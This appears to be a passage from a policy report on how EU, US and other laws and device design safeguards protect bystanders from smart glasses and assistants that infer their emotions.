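Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, distinguishes recording data from processing it only to perform a function. The difference affects how much data can leak later. Not recording data doesn't exempt a device from the GDPR, because using data counts as processing even if nobody saves it.

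### Why emotions have no category of their own

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Emotions are not on the list. Much of the list goes back to a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, which was written when hardly anyone was measuring strangers' feelings and concentrated on facts that people had long used to discriminate against each other.

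An emotion reading gets extra protection only if it belongs to one of the categories listed in Article 9. Without face recognition, it rarely counts as biometric data under that article.

Health is the more promising category. Recital 35 of the GDPR counts information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data, whatever its source, so there is a good argument that a pulse of 104 qualifies. The label "depressed" probably does too, but "amused" almost certainly doesn't. "Anxious" is harder to classify because it could describe a disorder or a passing mood. The pulse reading may therefore have stronger protection than the label, even though it reveals less about Ben's feelings.

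The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that data from online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data, even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the Article 9 prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, so a company that infers illness from faces can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its software is unreliable.

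The classification matters because a company may use ordinary personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's interests. For Article 9 data, the company also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, which a bystander has almost never given.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to people who process data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice set the limits of this exemption mainly in two cases, neither of which involved wearables.

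Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, put up a website about her fellow parishioners and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. In 2003 the European Court of Justice held that publishing such details to an unlimited number of people was not a household activity, and that the foot injury was health data.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite, and the footage helped the police find two suspects, one of whom complained. In 2014 the Court held that the exemption didn't cover a fixed camera that continuously filmed even part of a public space. Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection rules, though he could still argue under them that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home.

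The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, applied this case law to smart glasses in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (13 October 2026). Under the statement, wearers are exempt if they share a video only with a relative or friend, or use the glasses for translation in a private setting. They lose the exemption if they post the video to a public account or use the glasses for professional or political purposes.

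The hardest case is a wearer who films strangers in the street and shows nobody the footage. Read literally, *Ryneš* suggests that this wearer has to comply with the GDPR, while the Board's examples depend more on what happens to the footage afterwards. An assistant that watches everyone its user meets is much closer to Ryneš's camera, which ran day and night, than to a tourist's ten-second video. The Hamburg data protection authority took a strict view in September, concluding that wearers as well as Meta are responsible for getting bystanders' permission, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*.

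Another judgment, from 2018, fits Ana's assistant better than either of these. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland kept notes on the people they visited, without those people's knowledge, as a memory aid for later visits. The notes included people's beliefs and family circumstances. The Court held that this was not a household activity. An assistant's memory also contains notes on people who don't know about them. But the comparison is only partial, because the Witnesses were preaching to strangers on behalf of a community, while Ana was having lunch with a colleague.

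Even an exempt wearer has to obey other laws. In France, for example, it is a crime to record someone's private words, or their image in a private place, without consent. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The law presumes consent if people could see what was happening and didn't object. That presumption is reasonable when someone raises a phone, but much less so when the device looks like ordinary glasses.

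### Why the maker can be responsible when the wearer is not

The household exemption covers the private user, but not the companies that supply the means of processing. A company that decides why and how personal data is used is a controller, and is therefore responsible for the processing. The EDPB gives the example of an AI provider that analyses a smart-glasses image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question. Such a company has its own duties towards those people and can't rely on the wearer to inform them.

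The company then needs a legal basis, and the Board considers the main options weak. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board's reasoning that valid consent would be difficult to get from people who have no relationship with the company, and that consent obtained after the recording wouldn't count.

To rely on legitimate interest, a company must pass three tests. It must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not take precedence. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply these tests to AI training. For smart glasses, the Board thinks the last test would be "particularly difficult" to meet if a company used bystanders' data for AI training, or for commercial purposes beyond the service the wearer had asked for. Bystanders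 wouldn't expect either use, especially if they didn't know about the recording. The Hamburg authority similarly found Meta's training on other people's faces and voices generally unjustifiable.

The statement is preliminary. It binds no company and names no manufacturer, as Rijo (2026) notes in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. National authorities and courts still have to apply the GDPR to particular products.

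Its chapter on uses and risks covers hidden recording, overheard conversations, and face and voice recognition, but not emotion inference. The reasoning about controllers should still apply, because "How does Ben feel?" is a question about the wearer's surroundings. The reasoning about legitimate interest helps Ben less, because the Board's strongest doubts concern uses that go beyond the service the wearer requested. If Ana asks how Ben feels, inferring his mood is the service she requested. The company would still have to weigh his interests against hers, and it would need an Article 9 exception if the answer revealed something about his health.

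A maker's duties are less clear when its device never sends it data. The GDPR imposes duties on controllers and processors, but only encourages manufacturers that are neither to design products with privacy in mind. The maker of a camera like Scople, which keeps everything on the device, could argue that it processes no data. But in the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court held that the religious community was jointly responsible for its members' notes, although it might never have seen them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. A maker that designs and advertises a mood-reading function might be responsible on similar grounds, though no court seems to have decided this.

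### The Budapest Bank decision

The clearest GDPR decision on emotion analysis concerns Budapest Bank, which recorded customer service calls and used AI to search the recordings for keywords and signs of the caller's emotional state. The software ranked customers by how dissatisfied they were likely to be, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The bank kept the results, linked to the calls, for 45 days.

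The bank relied on its legitimate interest in improving its service and preventing complaints. But it had not told callers about the emotion analysis or given them a way to object. In its own impact assessment, the bank had recognised a high risk to people's rights and proposed safeguards, but it had not put them into practice. In February 2022 the Hungarian authority, NAIH, found violations of the rules on lawful processing, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It fined the bank 250 million forints (about €670,000 at the time), its highest fine up to then.

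The bank lost even though calling back an unhappy customer is one of the milder uses of an emotion reading. NAIH didn't need a special category for emotions, because the ordinary rules were enough. Most cases about bystanders would be harder. This one involved a single company that knew its customers' names and had written its own risk assessment, whereas a regulator looking into a friend's glasses would have no such document to request.

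### Ana and Ben under the GDPR

Ana is probably exempt during lunch, as long as she uses the reading only privately. The company that analyses Ben's face for her is not exempt, and it would struggle to justify the analysis, especially if his pulse counts as health data. When the assistant puts "Ben is anxious" into a handover note, the use becomes professional, and the employer most likely becomes the controller for the note. An organisation that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned normally has to inform that person within a month, so the employer ought to tell Ben. He could then ask for a copy of the data, dispute its accuracy, object to its use, and claim compensation for any damage. But the manager is unlikely to see one line in a handover note as a data protection matter, so Ben may never hear of it.

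### The pending reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The AI Act part became law in July 2026, but the part that would change the GDPR was still pending in early December. EU governments agreed on their position in the Council on 21 October. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations can start only after that. *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the EPP, was split.

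Four of the proposed changes matter most for bystanders:

| Subject | The GDPR today | The Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI | Companies often rely on legitimate interest, but this is disputed | A new Article 88bis expressly allows it for developing and operating AI |
| Sensitive data in AI training | Needs an Article 9 exception | Allowed if it is there only incidentally; companies must delete what they find or, if they can't, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |
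| Requests for a copy of one's data | Companies can refuse those that are clearly unfounded or excessive | Refusing becomes easier |
| Data breaches | Companies report them to the authority within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Companies report only those likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours |

The change to the legal basis is the most disputed. *AI* (2026), an article by noyb, the Austrian privacy group led by Max Schrems, calls it "digital expropriation" and says companies' interests in AI would automatically outweigh people's rights. KIberblick says instead that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because the new legal article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest. That seems the more natural reading of the text as KIberblick describes it, but an explicit mention of AI would probably strengthen a company's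 position in a close case. Since the new legal article covers operating AI as well as training it, a maker of glasses could cite it to justify reading Ben's mood as well as learning from his face.

People may also have less chance to refuse. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Council removed an unconditional right to object to the use of one's data for AI, which the Commission had proposed. People would instead rely on Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires them to give reasons related to their own situation and lets a company continue if it has compelling grounds. The change may make little practical difference to most bystanders, since the first hurdle, as Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German campaign group HateAid told Soares, is knowing that someone filmed you.

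Supporters argue that the rules are too complicated and cost too much. The Commission promises that its package will save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the changes would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Legal certainty is also a fair argument for the changes, since AI companies already train on personal data under a rule whose meaning is disputed.

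The EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* records that the data protection authorities did support the higher threshold for reporting breaches. For emotional data, the effect would depend on what companies regard as a high risk. A company that lost a log of thousands of strangers' moods might decide that such vague labels were unlikely to harm anyone, and not report the loss to any authority.

Making data requests easier to refuse could affect Ben most directly, because a request to his employer may be his only way to find the note. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used data requests to defend their rights at work.

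The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data worried the authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that it would shrink the concept significantly. The Council kept the existing definition. A narrower one could have helped companies argue that a face without a name is not personal data.

Germany's position shows how mixed the opposition is. noyb lists it among the supporters of the AI clause, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. Both may be true, because the German government's complaints were about matters such as the lack of an impact assessment and the protection of trade secrets.

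### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a bystander would have to find a narrower law that applies. Most of these laws cover identity, recordings or health, not moods.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known law of its kind, requires private parties to give notice and get a written release before they collect someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, without proving any other harm. The law has no household exemption, and its definition of a private party includes individuals, so in principle Ben could sue Ana as well as the maker of her glasses.

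He would have difficulty showing that the glasses collected the kind of data the law covers. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because friends had uploaded photos of him and Facebook had turned his face into a string of numbers. A federal appeals court ruled against him because those numbers could not identify him. The maker of a system that reads a stranger's expression but cannot recognise the stranger would have the same defence. But in 2022 a federal court in Illinois let a man's case proceed against Brainshark, whose software scanned faces in sales videos to judge the speakers' emotions. Unlike most bystanders, he knew about the video and had a relationship with the company that requested it.

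Laws on recording conversations are older and more useful. Ambrose (2026) points out in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that every state has them, many since the 1960s. Federal law and most states allow a conversation to be recorded if one participant agrees, so Ana's own consent is usually enough. About a dozen states require everyone's consent. In California, Ben could claim $5,000 if Ana's glasses recorded a confidential conversation without his agreement, even if the software neither knew his name nor judged his mood. But these laws protect what people say, and a camera can measure a pulse without recording any words. A loud conversation in a canteen may also not count as confidential.

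California also has a 1970s law that comes close to regulating emotion sensing. It forbids anyone to examine "voice stress patterns" to determine whether a person is telling the truth, unless that person has agreed in writing beforehand. Victims can claim at least $1,000. The legislature was thinking of lie detectors, and a label like "anxious" falls outside the law unless someone uses it to judge honesty. If Ana's glasses told her that Ben's voice suggested he was lying, he might be able to sue.

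Health privacy laws mostly don't protect bystanders. The federal law HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, not makers of glasses. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is broader. It covers vital signs and health information that a company infers with an algorithm, and it protects people who aren't the company's customers. But it applies only to data that can reasonably be linked to a particular person, it excludes people acting as employees, and anyone who sues must show an injury to their business or property, so embarrassment isn't enough.

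In 2024, Colorado and California became the first states to add neural data to their privacy laws. Neural data comes from measuring nervous system activity, for instance with a headband that records brain waves. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it doesn't cover a mood inferred from a face. Only public officials can enforce these provisions in either state, so a bystander couldn't sue under them.

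| Law | Could a bystander sue over a mood reading if nobody identified them? |
|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | Probably not, if the system can't identify them |
| Recording-consent laws | Only over the recording of their words |
| California's voice-stress law | Yes, but only if someone used the reading to judge their honesty |
| Washington's health-data law | Very unlikely |
| Neural-data laws | No |

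American courts can also award damages for intrusion into someone's private affairs, even if the person isn't identified by name. But the intrusion must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and people who sue over observation in public places usually lose. Hidden radar that measured a neighbour's heartbeat through a bedroom wall would support a much stronger claim than emotion-sensing glasses worn in a canteen.

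Legislators have begun to propose rules on emotion recognition itself. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1221, proposed to stop employers from using it in workplace surveillance. Like the EU's ban, it was meant to protect people from their employers, not from friends who wear emotion-sensing glasses.

### Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom

Canada has dealt with a case much like the imagined shopping mall that read its customers. In 2020 the federal privacy commissioner and two provincial counterparts reported on Cadillac Fairview, a company that had hidden cameras in information kiosks at 12 malls and used software to estimate shoppers' age and gender. It deleted the pictures almost immediately, but a contractor kept about five million numerical descriptions of faces. The company pointed to stickers on the mall doors that referred to its privacy policy, but the commissioners rejected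 this defence because no shopper would expect an information kiosk to analyse their face. They had no power to fine the company. The decision helps people whom shops analyse without naming them, but Canada's federal law, like the GDPR, exempts purely personal use.

Japanese guidance focuses on the purpose a company states for using personal data. CNIL's compendium of the G7 authorities' positions describes guidance on advertising displays that photograph passers-by, estimate attributes such as age or gender, and choose an advert to match. If the image can identify someone, the company must state this purpose clearly enough for people to predict it, even if it deletes the image immediately. The same should apply to a display that estimates mood. A bystander may also have a civil claim. Japanese judges tend to dismiss complaints about fixed security cameras that don't target anyone in particular,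 but the compendium suggests that glasses able to follow one person from place to place could justify damages or an order to stop.

The United Kingdom kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the household exemption, but has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. Its regulator, the ICO, has relied on warnings and guidance. In 2022 it said it had yet to see any emotion AI that met data protection requirements. It has also helped companies test wearables under supervision, and in September 2024 it accepted an app for smart glasses that reminds people of tasks and objects around the house and processes some of what it sees in the cloud. This flexibility can help a product that supports people with poor memories, but it gives British employees less certainty than a ban would.

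The compendium discusses inferring mood from sensor data as a risk to the wearer. It mentions bystanders mainly as people the glasses might film.

### Do these devices need new laws?

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that existing laws can deal with most of the problem. People also panicked about cameras and then about camera phones, and anyone can already livestream from a phone without a warning light. Courts in New York already forbade filming with phones, so they had to extend that rule only slightly to forbid visitors to wear smart glasses. Ambrose proposes a general federal privacy law and a ban on accessories that defeat the recording light, similar to many states' bans on covers that hide number plates from toll cameras.

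Bitkom makes a related case in Germany, where it prefers education and better product design to bans. It says the important questions aren't specific to one type of device, because phones, cars and household robots also have cameras and microphones. The subject is politically awkward because, in Bitkom's own survey of Germans aged 16 and over, 43% had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% didn't want other people to record them with a pair.

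In a letter of 22 October, *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*, the European consumer organisation BEUC warned that hidden cameras with AI features could make covert surveillance a normal part of life. It asked the EU to assess the risks and strengthen safeguards. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a coordinated EU position and mentioned gaps in the protection of bystanders. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen acknowledged the need for safeguards but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

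Some critics are taking legal action rather than waiting for new laws. Soares reports that HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and that Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban in November. The Dutch data protection authority examined six models and on 19 November advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The ruling is due by 24 December.

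ITIF's argument is strongest for secret filming and eavesdropping, which were illegal in many situations long before camera glasses existed. It is much weaker for emotion sensing, because measuring a stranger's pulse from across a table is new and the American laws that Ambrose relies on hardly cover it. A general federal privacy law might cover it, if it protected inferences and people who aren't customers.

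A ban on camera glasses would take a useful aid away from blind people while still allowing kitchen speakers, cars and meeting software to be used to infer people's moods. Bitkom's point about devices supports a different rule, though its members might not welcome it. Legislators could restrict inferring and storing the emotions of people who haven't agreed to it, whatever device does the sensing, with exceptions for emergencies and for aids that describe a visible expression only to their user and then delete the data. This rule would be hard to enforce against private individuals but easier to enforce against the companies that sell the function, because there are few of them and they have to advertise what their products do.

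## Which design rules protect bystanders, and how well do they work?

A law against inferring strangers' emotions would help Ben only if companies built their devices to comply. They can add safeguards before the software infers anything, while it processes the signal, or before an assistant stores or sends the result, and they can warn people nearby. Early safeguards usually protect bystanders best because they prevent the software from creating an emotion label that could leak, but the user also loses whatever the label was meant to provide.

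### Reading nobody, or only the user

The simplest safeguard is to leave out emotion recognition. That used to mean deleting one component, a classifier trained to match faces or voices to emotions. A multimodal language model has no such component and answers "How does he feel?" with the same abilities it uses to describe a menu, so the maker has to train it to decline the question or filter its answers. A filter that looks for emotion words would catch "he seems anxious" but miss "I'd go easy on him today". The maker therefore has to test with many phrasings whether the assistant still reveals bystanders' emotions, even indirectly.

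The alternative is to read only the enrolled user's emotions. Ana would record a few sentences when she set up her glasses, and the software would turn them into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes her voice. It would make another voiceprint from each later utterance and pass the utterance to the emotion software only if the two voiceprints were similar enough.

A system meant to analyse only its user, Ana, still has to process the voice of a bystander, Ben, to find out that it isn't hers, just as a camera has to find a face before it can blur it. How much this matters depends on the design. The safest approach is to compare Ben's voiceprint only with Ana's, delete it within a second or so, and run no emotion software until the system has finished the comparison. If the system instead keeps the voiceprints of everyone it has rejected so that it can reject them faster next time,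 it creates a register of bystanders.

Filters also make mistakes. If one wrongly accepts 5% of other people's utterances and the glasses hear 200 of those a day, it lets through 10 a day, or about 300 a month. The mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly, since a sister who sounds like Ana might account for most of them. The sister would have no record of her own, because the software would falsely file her anger under Ana's name.

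A stricter threshold lets fewer strangers through but rejects the user more often. Makers have a reason to be lenient with voice commands, because people get annoyed when a device ignores them. A missing mood reading hardly inconveniences anyone, so the threshold for emotion software can be much stricter. If the software accepted only 1% of other voices, 2 bystander utterances a day would get through, and that protection would probably be worth losing a fifth of Ana's own readings.

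Hardware that barely picks up other people avoids much of the problem. The Sense glasses from Emteq Labs, for example, measure the skin of the wearer's own face. Microphones are harder to limit to the wearer. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google's new glasses have directional microphones that focus on the wearer's voice by default. These microphones will presumably still pick up some of what Ben says across a small table.

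### Keeping the processing on the device

If the glasses did all the calculations themselves, showed Ana the result and then overwrote the video, contractors couldn't watch the footage, companies couldn't train models on it, and police and insurers couldn't obtain it. But Ana could still read the result and her assistant could still write it down, so the software has to delete the result along with the video.

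Few camera glasses seem to work this way. The Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs in September and October, and all the AI features it tried sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU (*The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, 2026). One pair sent traffic to a server in China, although its app's privacy statement named Singapore. Buyers therefore can't rely on such statements to find out where the data goes, and someone has to measure the traffic instead.

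When a model is too large to run on the glasses, a company can encrypt the data on its way to the cloud and process it in a secured environment. Google encrypts what its glasses send, but Pogorelec notes that it does not yet use Private AI Compute, its secured environment, for them. Even on a perfectly secured server, the model would infer that Ben is anxious and report it to Ana.

### Masking faces and voices

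Another approach is to remove information before it reaches the main model. When a wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about a scene, Google's glasses are designed to redact bystanders' faces first. Google presented this as a privacy measure, not specifically as protection against emotion recognition, but it should help with both because Gemini doesn't receive the bystanders' facial expressions. It may be the most useful of Google's measures for Ben.

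However, *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the redaction covers only questions to Gemini, not the photos and videos that wearers save. Ana could therefore photograph Ben and later ask a different AI model how he felt. Redaction also doesn't remove his posture or voice, and it may leave enough bare skin visible on his neck or hands to estimate a pulse.

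It also has to work in every frame. If the software missed a face in 2% of frames and the errors were independent, a question that used ten frames would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one clear view of the face. Google has published no error rate showing how often this happens, and Pogorelec advises testing the feature before relying on it.

Redacting faces withholds information from the users with the best reason to want it. A blind wearer who asks whether a colleague is smiling can't get an answer if the colleague's face has been redacted. Google could let people who know the wearer opt out of redaction, but then the glasses would have to recognise them.

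Most research on masking tries to hide who someone is and leaves the emotion readable. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical fixes for emotion AI's privacy problems. Only six considered how sensitive the inferred emotion was, and only two tried to prevent the inference.

The most common methods show why this matters:

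- **Federated learning** trains a shared model on many people's devices, which send back changes to the model instead of the raw recordings. The finished model can still read emotions.
- **Adversarial learning**, as these papers used it, trains a system to discard clues to age, gender or identity while it keeps the clues to emotion. This does little for Ben, whose name Ana's assistant can get from her calendar.
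- **Differential privacy** adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data contributed to a result. If a shop counts excited customers and adds noise with the common privacy setting ε = 0.5, the average error is 1/ε, or two customers, which hardly matters in a crowd of 800. The same noise would make a count of one person, which can only be 0 or 1, useless.

Voice masking shows the same priorities. The VoicePrivacy Challenge of 2024, an international research contest, asked teams to disguise speakers while preserving both their words and their emotions. When the organisers' own example systems disguised the recordings, the accuracy of software that sorted them into four emotions fell from about 71% to under 60%. The contest counted this drop as lost usefulness, though a bystander would consider it a benefit.

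The two papers on blocking the inference describe different methods. One method, intended for smart speakers, adds noise to speech so that software cannot recognise emotions in it. The other alters facial images to hide micro-expressions, the brief movements people make when they try to suppress a feeling. Both methods could help Ben without making him unrecognisable to Ana. However, changes designed to defeat one recognition system may not defeat the next, particularly if its developers train it on altered recordings.

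### Removing the pulse from video

A person's pulse is easier to remove from video than an expression, because viewers can't see it. The software finds the skin in each frame, estimates the small colour change that repeats with the heartbeat, and subtracts it or replaces it with an invented one. *Eliminating Physiological Information from Facial Videos* (2017), by Weixuan Chen and Rosalind Picard, described a way to remove the pulse, and *PulseEdit* (2022) showed that software could also substitute a different one. In both cases, the edited video looked nearly the same to a viewer, but the pulse-reading methods the researchers tried no longer recovered the true heart rate.

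Video loses very little usefulness when the pulse is filtered out, at least for holiday videos and video calls. A maker could run the filter inside the camera, before any app received the picture, and switch it off only for users who wanted to measure their own pulse. The filter wouldn't hide Ben's frown or his tight voice, and it would need retesting whenever someone found a better way to read the pulse. It also drains a small battery and doesn't protect people filmed by cameras without it.

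### Limits on what an assistant remembers

The next safeguard is to keep any label the assistant produces out of long-term memory. Even a one-day limit on storing labels would have protected Ben, because Ana asked for the handover note several days after the lunch.

A good rule might be to keep what people have told the user, with its source, and discard what the software inferred from their bodies. If Ben tells Ana that he is nervous about his mother's operation, she may reasonably want a reminder to ask how it went, so banning all information about other people's feelings would go too far. The assistant can distinguish Ben's remark from a guess based on his pulse only if it records where each statement came from. Ben's remark could still reach the wrong person, but the rule would remove the least reliable and least expected information.

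### Checking messages before they go out

The remaining safeguard is to check each message against the five parameters of contextual integrity before it is shared. In the handover note, a program would detect that a guess about Ben's emotions was going to his manager without his knowledge, and would remove the sentence containing it. The program would also have to check searches, calendar entries and clicks.

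Developers have tried three ways of getting an assistant to respect such norms.

**Prompting** is the easiest safeguard to add, but its results are the least dependable. In the small trial with invented shoppers, an instruction not to use irrelevant information made oversharing worse. Other prompts have helped, but developers can't assume that a sensible instruction will work.

**Training** can change the model itself. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues trained models on only about 700 invented examples. The reward was the share of necessary items that a reply included minus the share of forbidden items. A reply that revealed everything scored 1 − 1 = 0, as did one that revealed nothing, so the models learned to share selectively. They disclosed less on PrivacyLens, a benchmark they hadn't trained on, and remained about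 as helpful.

**Separate checks** have produced the largest measured improvements. *Privacy in Action* (2025) tested a checker that identifies each flow of information and judges it before the agent replies. Leakage fell from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o and from 36.08% to 7.30% with DeepSeek-R1, without making the agents less helpful. The broker for wearable data leaked even less often, but its task is easier because it can answer "Did I sleep enough?" with a number, whereas a handover note has to contain free text about people.

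Average helpfulness scores can hide wrongly blocked messages, which matter a lot in daily use. Suppose an assistant sends 100 messages a day and 2 of them improperly mention a bystander's feelings. A checker that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would block an average of 1.8 bad messages and 4.9 harmless ones a day. Nearly three quarters of the messages it blocked would be harmless, and many users would switch it off.

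Deleting the doubtful sentence causes less trouble than blocking the whole message. The assistant could also ask Ana, who would probably take out "Ben is anxious" if she saw it highlighted. But people stop reading such questions when they get too many, and Ana can't consent for Ben. No published test seems to have measured how well these checks work on emotions that a device inferred from a bystander, so the percentages are only a rough guide to his case.

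### Recording lights

All these safeguards work without Ben's knowledge. Makers of smart glasses mostly address bystanders through a small light on the frame.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) thinks the indicator lights on current smart glasses leave many people unaware that they are being recorded. According to SmarterArticles, the EDPB's October statement calls for indicators visible in many lighting conditions and suggests adding shutter sounds, spoken commands, opt-in phone alerts, and frames that are easier to tell from ordinary glasses. The EDPB also says that the signals should be difficult or impossible to disable, and that the glasses should not record when someone covers the indicator. It adds that people with impaired vision may not see a light, and that others could mistake a white one for glare.

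The Dutch tests suggest that products fall well short of this. Only one of the six pairs of glasses had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. Five of the six kept recording when a sticker covered the light, although the manufacturers said this should be impossible. The authority did not name the brands, so bystanders can't tell which glasses have these faults.

Makers can fix some of these faults. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reports that an update closed that loophole on Meta's glasses, but also that a German regulator found the light hard to see outdoors. People can also disable the light by altering the hardware. SmarterArticles describes a hobbyist who charged $60 to do this to Ray-Ban Meta glasses while leaving the camera working. Meta has since begun disabling the camera on glasses whose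 light has been tampered with.

A brighter light would not be enough to warn bystanders of emotion sensing. According to Meta's own documents, cited in Knake (2026), *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?*, the light comes on when the wearer captures something for the gallery and is off for AI functions. Ben would see a light if Ana took a picture of her soup, but he might see nothing if she asked the assistant to look at him and say how he felt. Germany's Federal Network Agency had cited the light as its reason for not banning the glasses. It told Knake that it had not physically inspected the model in question and could not yet assess the AI functions.

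Google set out its own privacy measures in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026), four weeks before its glasses were due to go on sale on 10 December. According to Pogorelec, the glasses' light comes on for photos and videos saved to the gallery, and sensors are designed to block capture if someone covers or tampers with the light.

Bystanders can't tell from any of these signals that software is inferring emotions. The same is true of the sounds and phone alerts that the EDPB suggests, unless the maker adds a message saying so. A camera light also doesn't show whether a microphone or radar sensor is on, or whether software will analyse a saved video later. In the EU, the notice most likely to mention emotion recognition is the one the AI Act requires businesses to give, but private wearers don't have to give it.

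### What wearers and bystanders want

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared what wearers and bystanders want by surveying 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in mainland China. The survey first explained to everyone what the lights mean, and presented six situations, such as a meeting with colleagues and a gym full of strangers. Most people in both groups still considered the lights inadequate.

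| Answer | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator lights are sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| They are too small and easily overlooked | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| They mean nothing to people unfamiliar with them | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Sound alerts would help | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| Phone notifications would help | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer should tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Bystanders were less keen than wearers on having the wearer tell them about the sensing. They may prefer a warning that doesn't depend on the wearer's politeness, or one they don't have to respond to immediately.

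Bystanders and wearers disagreed most about control. Bystanders wanted more say over sharing than wearers were willing to accept, and they more often expected the wearer to ask first. In the gym, the gap over sharing was 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Depending on the situation, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something if they noticed the glasses, usually avoid the camera. At work, 35% said they would accept it, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that workplace dynamics discourage people from resisting. This means a warning would help Ben least at work, where a mood reading could do him the most harm.

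The team then asked ten researchers or designers and ten experienced users of camera glasses to rate 12 safeguards. One was a ring of lights with separate colours for video, livestreaming and AI processing. The ring comes closest to what Ben would need, but its AI colour would look the same whether the glasses were translating a menu or inferring his mood. Users gave the ring 5.7 out of 7 for protecting privacy, while the researchers and designers gave it 3.9.

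Users and researchers both gave their highest protection scores (6.0 and 6.8) to software that switches off recording in sensitive places such as changing rooms. Automatic face blurring also scored well, although one user said that the glasses could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge even without blurring. These are opinions from 20 people who looked at descriptions and mock-ups, so they show what people might accept, not how well the designs work. Both studies asked about recording, and people might want stricter rules for emotion inference.

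### Phone alerts and ways to refuse

One interviewee asked about alerts, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" Juston Payne, who manages the product at Google, similarly told Eadicicco that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" if people don't know what to do next. Google has explored notifying phones when its glasses are nearby, but people on a busy street could get many useless alerts. Limiting the camera by location is also still being researched, and Payne thinks wearers might get around it by putting their phones in airplane mode.

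Opt-out signals would give bystanders something to do. Wang and colleagues tested several ideas:

- **Gestures:** an open palm tells the camera to stop. The camera has to be watching to see it, and none of the users chose this for public places.
- **Markers:** bystanders wear a printed code or an infrared emitter. They have to buy and wear it before they know they'll need it, and one participant compared this to blaming the victim.
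- **Broadcast preferences:** a phone tells nearby devices "do not record me". This excludes people without a smartphone, and the signal itself announces that someone is there.
- **Permission requests:** the glasses ask each person's phone before recording. Users gave this 5.8 out of 7 for protection and 2.6 for ease of use, because a tourist might have to ask a hundred people.

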